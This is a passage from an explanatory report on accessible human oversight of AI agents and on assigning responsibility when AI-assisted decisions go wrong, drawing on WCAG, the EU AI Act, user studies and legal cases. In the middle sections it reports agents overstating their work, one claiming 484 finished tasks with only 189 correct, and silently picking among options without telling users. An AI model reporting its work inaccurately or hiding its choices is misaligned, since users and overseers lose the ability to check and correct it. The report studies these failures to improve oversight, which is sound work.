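The teacher operates the system himself. A disabled person may instead be subject to a decision that someone else makes with AI, as when a benefits office refuses a deaf person's claim. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) makes a similar distinction between bias that disabled people encounter while using AI and bias that arises when others use AI on their data. People in these two positions need different controls. A blind caseworker who oversees the AI reads dozens of files a day and can learn shortcuts,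 so she needs an interface she can work with quickly. The deaf claimant has no training and sees only one refusal, but needs to understand it and contest it in time.

### Controls that exist but don't work

The main standard for accessible websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the web standards body W3C. A tester can check a page against each of its criteria. Version 2.2 dates from October 2023 and kept almost all the earlier criteria, according to W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2*.

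| Control | Who can't use it | WCAG 2.2 criterion | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red border marks doubtful recommendations | A caseworker who can't tell red from green | 1.4.1 Use of Color | The word "doubtful" as well |
| An approval prompt vanishes after 15 seconds | A blind user whose screen reader is still reading it aloud | 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable | A way to remove or extend the limit |
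| A tiny stop button sits between two others | A user with a tremor | 2.5.8 Target Size (Minimum) | A bigger button, or more space around it |
| A stop button responds only to a mouse | A user who relies on the keyboard | 2.1.1 Keyboard | A key that does the same job |
| A refusal letter gives only a telephone number for appeals | A deaf claimant, or one who can't speak | None | |

W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* gives designers three options for time limits. Users can turn the limit off beforehand, lengthen it to at least ten times the default, or get a warning and at least 20 seconds to extend it with a simple action, which they can repeat at least ten times. W3C makes exceptions for real-time events such as auctions, for limits over 20 hours, and for cases where extra time would defeat the purpose of the activity. It also accepts a short-lived notice if the same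 information stays available elsewhere, such as a pop-up for an email that remains in the inbox. An agent could therefore keep unanswered requests in a list until the user gets to them.

The criterion doesn't specify what an agent should do when time runs out. With the countdown that Yan suggests for reversible actions, the agent would treat a slow reader's silence as consent. If the user can't undo an action, the agent should treat an expired prompt as a refusal.

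A stop button can also meet the size rule and still be hard to hit. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* sets a minimum of 24 by 24 CSS pixels (a unit that stays roughly the same apparent size across screens), but a smaller button passes if nothing else is too close. For important controls, which surely include a stop button, W3C suggests the stricter minimum of 44 by 44 in *Understanding SC 2.5.5 Target Size (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*.

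No WCAG criterion covers the telephone line, because the guidelines are about web content. The office's website could pass every test and still send deaf claimants to a number they can't use. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, lists functional criteria that the phone line would fail, including use without hearing, without speech and with limited cognition. The directive covers only certain products and services and may not apply to benefit appeals, but the office can use the list as a check. The office could take appeals online, by post and in person as well as by phone, and start the deadline only once the claimant has the letter in a form she can read, such as braille. Phoning claimants before refusing them might improve the office's decisions, but those who can't use the phone would need a text or sign-language alternative.

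### What a page can pass without

An agent's plan to "reconcile the ledger and prune stale entries" can have good contrast and work with a keyboard and screen reader, but the user may still not know that the agent is about to delete records. WCAG has some criteria on readable language, but none tests whether a person can tell from a plan what an agent will do. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) draws on a wider set of accessibility guidance to argue that information for reviewers and supervisors must be understandable as well as correct.

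Text that a model generates anew each time is also harder to check than a fixed page. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that AI tools told blind users to click "the green button" or look at a screenshot, even after the users had said they were blind. WCAG criterion 1.3.3 prohibits instructions that rely only on colour, shape or position, but a designer who tests some of a model's answers can't be sure that the others will meet it.

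### Article 16(l) of the AI Act

The European Disability Forum's *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022) pointed out that the draft AI Act still had no mandatory accessibility requirement in April 2022. The final Act has one for high-risk systems. Article 16(l), reproduced in the European Union's *Article 16, EU AI Act* (2024), requires providers to ensure that these systems comply with accessibility requirements "in accordance with" two directives, the European Accessibility Act and the directive on public bodies' websites and mobile apps. Under Recital 80, which explains the duty, providers should build accessibility into the design as far as possible.

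The words "in accordance with" could mean that the duty covers every high-risk system, or only those to which one of the directives already applies. The narrower reading might leave out the screen on which a caseworker reviews claims. *EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, seems closer to the broader reading, since it calls the provision more than a cross-reference and describes inaccessibility as a potential safety risk. That reading also fits better with Article 14, because a caseworker who can't read a warning can't oversee the system. An office that employs disabled caseworkers should put the requirement in its contract rather than wait for a court to decide which reading is correct.

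The duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules. It falls on the provider and concerns the system, so it wouldn't fix the office's telephone-only appeals. It also doesn't apply to the agent on a home computer, which isn't high-risk. The European Disability Forum's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* asked for a duty covering all AI, on the grounds that a smart-home system can endanger a disabled person whatever its legal category. The home agent poses a similar risk, because a person who can't use its stop button may have nobody else to press it.

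### Checking a description without seeing the picture

Most of the research on disabled people's control of AI concerns people who are blind or have low vision. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) checked an AI's description of an object by asking a sighted person or trying a second app. One became suspicious because the descriptions disagreed about whether something was a clock or a hat. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), people found checking easiest when they already knew the subject, but they often turned to AI when they had nothing to check it against. Explanations may not help. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that some systems explain their results with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the result and are useless to someone who can't see them.

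Disagreement between AI descriptions of an image can be a useful warning that some details may be unreliable. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind and low-vision people AI descriptions of nine difficult images and asked them to point out anything unreliable. For each image, participants got either one description, a list of nine descriptions from three companies' models, or a summary of where those nine descriptions agreed and disagreed.

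| | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Wrongly flagged claims, in total | 5 of 24 | 17 of 101 | 13 of 118 |

The participants became more suspicious, but a smaller share of their suspicions was wrong. The images were chosen to be hard, so people would gain less on easy ones. Comparing models also can't reveal a mistake they all make. And if the picture is a bank statement, the user has to send it to three companies instead of one.

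### Choices that agents make without telling the user

When an agent chooses between three similar hotels on a screen, a sighted user can see the options, follow the pointer and notice which one it clicks. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, point out that a blind user gets little of this information. They also tested whether an agent could work the way many disabled people do. On 60 everyday tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 78% of the time under normal conditions, 42% with only a keyboard and 28% with a magnified screen. An agent that can't work from the keyboard is likely to have trouble handing a half-finished task to someone who can't use a mouse.

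Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, studied four blind and low-vision people who used an agent for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 113 cases it made a mistake. In another 107, the user had left out something the agent needed, such as a travel date, and it carried on with blanks or defaults. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one. For example, when asked for the cheapest sparkling water, it chose between equally cheap bottles without mentioning that they had different flavours and ratings.

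Follow-up interviews showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of such cases. The interviews covered only about a dozen ambiguous tasks, so the figure means little more than "nearly always". It still exposes a weakness in relying on interruption, because these users could have stopped the agent at any time but had no reason to.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) followed eight blind people for three weeks as they gave an agent 1,258 commands in ordinary desktop programs. With GPT-5, the agent completed 52.5% of them. It once reported that Word had no option for custom margins when asked to set them. When asked to save a file as a PDF, it chose the format but never pressed the final "Save". Some participants avoided using it for banking, passwords and personal documents, so the success rate covers only the tasks they were willing to give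 it. Newer models probably fail less often, but blind users still need a way to tell when a task has failed.

### Morae, an agent that stops to ask

Peng and colleagues built Morae to catch these hidden choices. At each step, it checks whether several options match the request or the user has left out something important. If so, it first collects the details the user will need, such as prices and ratings, then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. It plays different sounds for clicking, typing and asking a question, and users can have a second model check the result.

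On 256 test tasks, Morae paused at the right point in about 70% of the cases that needed a pause, compared with 59% for OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent of the time. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early. Morae succeeded on 66% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 51% for Operator, but on only 45% of those that didn't, compared with 56% for Operator. So asking can lower success on tasks that don't need it, even when the agent asks fairly well.

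Ten blind and low-vision people then used each of three agents to try nine tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a word processor. Morae is based on TaxyAI, an open-source agent.

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time taken, in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |

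All ten participants preferred Morae. The sample is small, the researchers were testing their own system, and the tasks came from a test set in which half needed a pause. Users with simpler requests would benefit less from the extra time.

### Independence without silent decisions

In the interviews after the field study, tasks took participants an average of 42 seconds with the agent and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone. Saving that time makes users more independent, but approval prompts can cancel the gain. If hearing and answering a prompt takes 25 seconds, seven prompts use up the 175 seconds saved. Sighted users can check the same prompts with a few glances, so an approval rule that protects them with little delay could leave blind users no better off than before.

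The best first step is for the agent to ask less often, at the points where the user's answer matters. One of Kodandaram and colleagues' participants wanted the agent "to ask me before clicking something important", which is much narrower than approving every click. For a hotel booking, the agent could search and compare alone, then pause once with the three best rooms, their prices and the cancellation terms. The user should also be able to change how often it pauses, because disabled people don't all want the same amount of control. One of Morae's testers was happy for the agent to proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses. In the three-week museum study *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), six blind people shared control with a guide robot and preferred to let it lead in some situations.

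Offering the same information in several forms adds no steps for the user. A sound can signal a pause to a blind user, but a deaf user needs text or vibration. Someone with a cognitive disability may need shorter sentences and one choice at a time. All of them benefit from being able to adjust how long they have to answer a prompt, but they still need limits set in advance on anything the agent does too fast to interrupt.

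A trusted helper can catch problems that a user couldn't learn about from any interface, such as a photo that would embarrass the sender. But the helper sees whatever the user needs checked. If the café worker were blind and her brother read her post, he would learn that her claim depends on his money, and he might have his own view of what she should tell the office. The European Accessibility Act lists privacy among its functional criteria, and an agent doesn't meet that criterion if a user must show a relative her bank account to use it safely. The tool could let her share a single item with the private details removed, and let the helper comment but not approve. A public office could provide a trained assistant with a duty of confidentiality. Helpers are best kept for rare, serious decisions, because someone who needs a relative for every payment is still dependent, though in a different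 way.

### A test with disabled participants

A designer can find out whether the controls work by watching disabled people use them, with their own assistive technology and an account full of invented data:

1. Give each participant a realistic job in which the agent also tries several things nobody asked for, such as sharing a file. Don't say when these will come.
2. Record whether the participant notices each one without a hint.
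3. Ask what will happen if the agent goes ahead, and compare the answer with the real effect.
4. Ask the participant to refuse some of the actions, then check that the agent really didn't carry them out.
5. Let other harmful actions go through on the test account, and see whether the participant can find and reverse them.
6. Leave one prompt to expire and repeat the main steps by keyboard alone, as NHS Digital's *There is time to read and act on things* recommends for web pages with time limits.

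Afterwards, the designer can show participants a list of the actions that ran, as in Yan's experiment, and ask whether each was fine or unwanted, or whether they weren't sure. If a participant marks an action as unwanted, they missed it at the time. The designer should also record how long each step took and whether anyone had to help.

Suppose eight blind participants each encounter five actions that an AI system takes without being asked, 40 in all. They notice 34, correctly explain 20 and, when asked, can refuse 38. The prompts need rewriting, because participants notice 14 actions that they can't correctly explain. Enlarging the refuse button would achieve little, because they can already refuse almost every action.

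Testing with eight people is enough to find common barriers but not to rule out rarer ones. If all eight are blind, a problem that affects one blind user in five has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, and one that affects one in twenty has a 34% chance. A mixed group is less likely to reveal these problems because fewer participants share the relevant need. With two blind people, two deaf people, two people with tremors and two with cognitive disabilities, the test would miss the one-in-five problem 64% of the time.

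## Recording duties and settling responsibility when a decision goes wrong

If a test shows that blind users can't tell what an approval prompt will do, someone has to rewrite the prompt. If an audit shows that the AI misreads payslips, someone has to stop the affected decisions. An organisation should assign these duties before anything goes wrong, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

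### A record of duties for a refused claim

For each type of decision, the benefits office can write down who proposes it, who makes it, who checks it, who can stop it, who answers for it and who hears an appeal. It should also list the information and time each needs. Here is a possible entry for refusing help with rent when an item of income is unclear, as in the café worker's claim.

| Duty | Who has it | Information needed | Time needed |
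|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The AI system | The whole file and the current rent limits | Seconds |
| Decide | The caseworker | The full file, a list of what the AI left out, and the claimant's own account | 30 minutes, including a phone call |
| Check | A senior caseworker | The file and the caseworker's reasons | 10 minutes, before the letter goes out |
| Stop | The caseworker for this claim, the duty manager for all refusals | Reports of faults, and a warning if refusals suddenly rise | A one-day hold on every refusal letter |
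| Answer for it | The head of the office | Audit results, caseloads and the AI's known weaknesses | Half a day a month, and more after a serious error |
| Hear an appeal | An official or tribunal with no part in the refusal | Everything above, plus any new evidence from the claimant | Enough to decide afresh before she loses her flat |

The entry names specific posts because when a duty is assigned to "the team", no particular person is responsible for it. The head answers for the decision because the head sets the caseloads and can switch the system off. The caseworker is still responsible for how she does her own part.

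The office can use the times to check whether its plan is possible. If each of the 1,500 refusals and unclear claims a month takes 40 minutes to decide and check, the work takes 1,000 hours, which is more than eight people can do at 120 hours each. Six people would have less than 29 minutes per claim, so the office would have to hire more people or record that reviews will be shorter and justify it.

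The office also needs a log of what happened on each claim, to compare with the plan. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a log a "decision–action lineage". It records a case from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effects, with an entry for every handover between agents.

Suppose an appeal tribunal finds that the brother's money was a loan and overturns the café worker's refusal. If the log shows that the caseworker had four minutes and no list of omitted documents, the head is mainly at fault. If she had half an hour, opened the brother's letter and ignored it, she is largely at fault, and the senior caseworker also missed the mistake. If the provider knew that its system ranked family letters badly and told nobody, the provider shares the responsibility.

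### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Several of the framework's provisions correspond to rows of the table. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. Under Map 3.5, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. Under Manage 2.4, they should make someone responsible for overriding or switching off a system that departs from its intended use. Govern 2.3 makes senior leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk, and Measure 3.3 covers ways for affected people to report problems and appeal.

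NIST leaves each organisation to decide who does what and how much time they get. The benefits office could therefore follow the framework on paper while giving its caseworkers one minute per refusal. The office added the time column itself, and it is probably the part managers will most want to leave out.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Even a complete table can't show that anyone controls the outcome. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments accepted the principle before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it. They think having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

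The first condition, **tracking**, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter and the facts that bear on them, and would respond differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

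The second condition, **tracing**, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

### Testing the café worker's refusal

The office can test tracking by changing one fact in copies of her file. In the original, her brother's letter calls the money a loan. In one copy, the letter could say he pays her for working in his shop on Saturdays. If the office's rules count wages but not loans as income, the two files should lead to different decisions. If the AI recommends refusal for both, it is responding to the deposits and ignoring the reason for them.

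The condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so a caseworker can make up for the AI's failure by reading the letter and granting the claim, but not if they see only the five-item summary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that designers can also satisfy the condition by keeping a system away from situations it handles badly, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. The office could do the same by sending every claim that involves family money to a caseworker, with no AI summary.

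Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. Suppose the provider's engineers know the AI ranks family letters badly, but assume caseworkers read the whole file. The caseworker knows she will have to justify the refusal, but believes the AI shows her everything relevant. No one involved both understands the system and feels responsible for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure between programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines such a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

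The office can close the gap by getting the provider to list the system's known weaknesses and having the head of the office, who already answers for refusals, learn them. Asking the head what the AI would do with the brother's letter, and who would answer for the result, would be a better test than a signature on the list, which would be weak evidence of understanding.

The conditions don't specify how responsive a system must be, or to whose reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on the context. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If the head knowingly set the AI to treat all family money as income to save money, the unjust refusals would be under the head's control, but it would at least be clear whom to blame.

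### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, the person who had control is not always the one who takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

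One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. This misled them into shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

The way an organisation defines a fault can also create a crumple zone. Elish explains that, under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the failure is by definition the pilot's. A benefits office would create the same problem if its contract defined the AI as working properly whenever a caseworker could override it, because every wrongful refusal would then count as the caseworker's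 error.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could detect the fault only through patients' reports of pain, and the press covered it only after months of investigation. Elish concludes that crumple zones are more likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. She studies how people perceive blame rather than who is legally liable, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

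### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and each time it treated her as a new object with no history, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid braking for a false alarm and to let the operator take over. That left 0.2 seconds. Uber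 had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radar signals might interfere.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used, according to Fox News. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide but never charged Uber. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

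Elish's idea only partly fits Vasquez. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and the job of watching the road, so she had control in those seconds, and it isn't a mistake to hold her responsible for not using it. But she had no control over the delayed braking or the disabled Volvo system. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes.

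The criminal case therefore punished a real failure but left out most of the others. This narrow focus began within days of the crash, when Tempe's police chief, quoted by Elish, said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility among several parties, which a criminal charge against one person can't do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. As he bent down to find his dropped phone, the car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people.

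In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving its Autopilot system. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that this made Tesla liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone. The trial judge upheld the judgment in February 2026.

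Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and no ruling had been reported when it filed further arguments in November. It argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that defects contributed and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

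Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $129 million in punitive damages and $172 million in total. Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* that a manufacturers' association argues the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

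McGee's recklessness doesn't determine Tesla's share of the responsibility, because a crash can have two causes. If he would have reached for his phone in any car, Tesla's marketing made no difference, although a defect in Autopilot still could have. If he reached for it because Tesla had led him to expect the car would stop, Tesla helped cause the recklessness it now blames for the crash. The 33% share the jury assigned to Tesla is one group's judgement about one crash, and the appeals court may yet overturn it. But the verdict shows that a court can hold a careless operator mainly responsible without excusing the company that designed the system.

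### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, there was no operator to blame. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. But Air Canada didn't allow claims after travel and refused to pay him the difference.

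Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Another page gave the correct rule, but Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

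The decision doesn't bind other courts, and responsibility for a misleading statement about a fare is much simpler to settle than responsibility for a fatal crash. But the reasoning also fits the benefits office's website, which might wrongly tell the café worker that she doesn't qualify. The office chose to let software answer her question, so it should correct the answer and consider her claim as if she had applied on the day she asked, whether or not the law on public bodies' liability requires it.

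### Should responsibility follow control?

These cases support holding people responsible for a decision in proportion to their real control over it. Blaming a caseworker for a letter that the software hid from her is unfair, and it is also ineffective because she can't change the software. Responsibility does more good when it falls on someone who can prevent the next mistake. In the Tesla appeal, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers similarly argues that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

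The obvious objection is that this principle rewards organisations for giving up control, because they would answer for less as they automated more. An office with caseworkers controls each refusal of a claim through them. If it dismisses them and lets the AI refuse claims alone, nobody in the office controls any particular refusal, so perhaps nobody there is responsible for it.

But the office controlled the choice to automate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. The head of the office chose the AI, decided which claims it would handle and could have switched it off. Whoever dismissed the caseworkers took on their share of the responsibility.

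This reply has limits, because a deployer controls the choice only as far as it can find out what it is choosing. If the provider hid a weakness that no reasonable test would have found, much of the responsibility passes to the provider, but an office that never asked for the AI's error rate can't say that it was misled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

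The claimant shouldn't have to wait while the office and the provider argue about this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. The office can apply the same distinction. It should pay the café worker what it owes her as soon as it finds the error, because it issued the refusal. It can then use the log to decide whether anyone deserves blame, and use its contract to recover money from the provider.

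The same reasoning applies if the design business's agent emails a client a price that is too low. The owner has to deal with the client, much as Air Canada had to deal with Moffatt. Her share of the blame depends on who decided that the agent could send the email without asking. She made that choice if she turned off the approval prompt, but it was mostly the provider's if the provider changed the default in an update and she never saw a notice.
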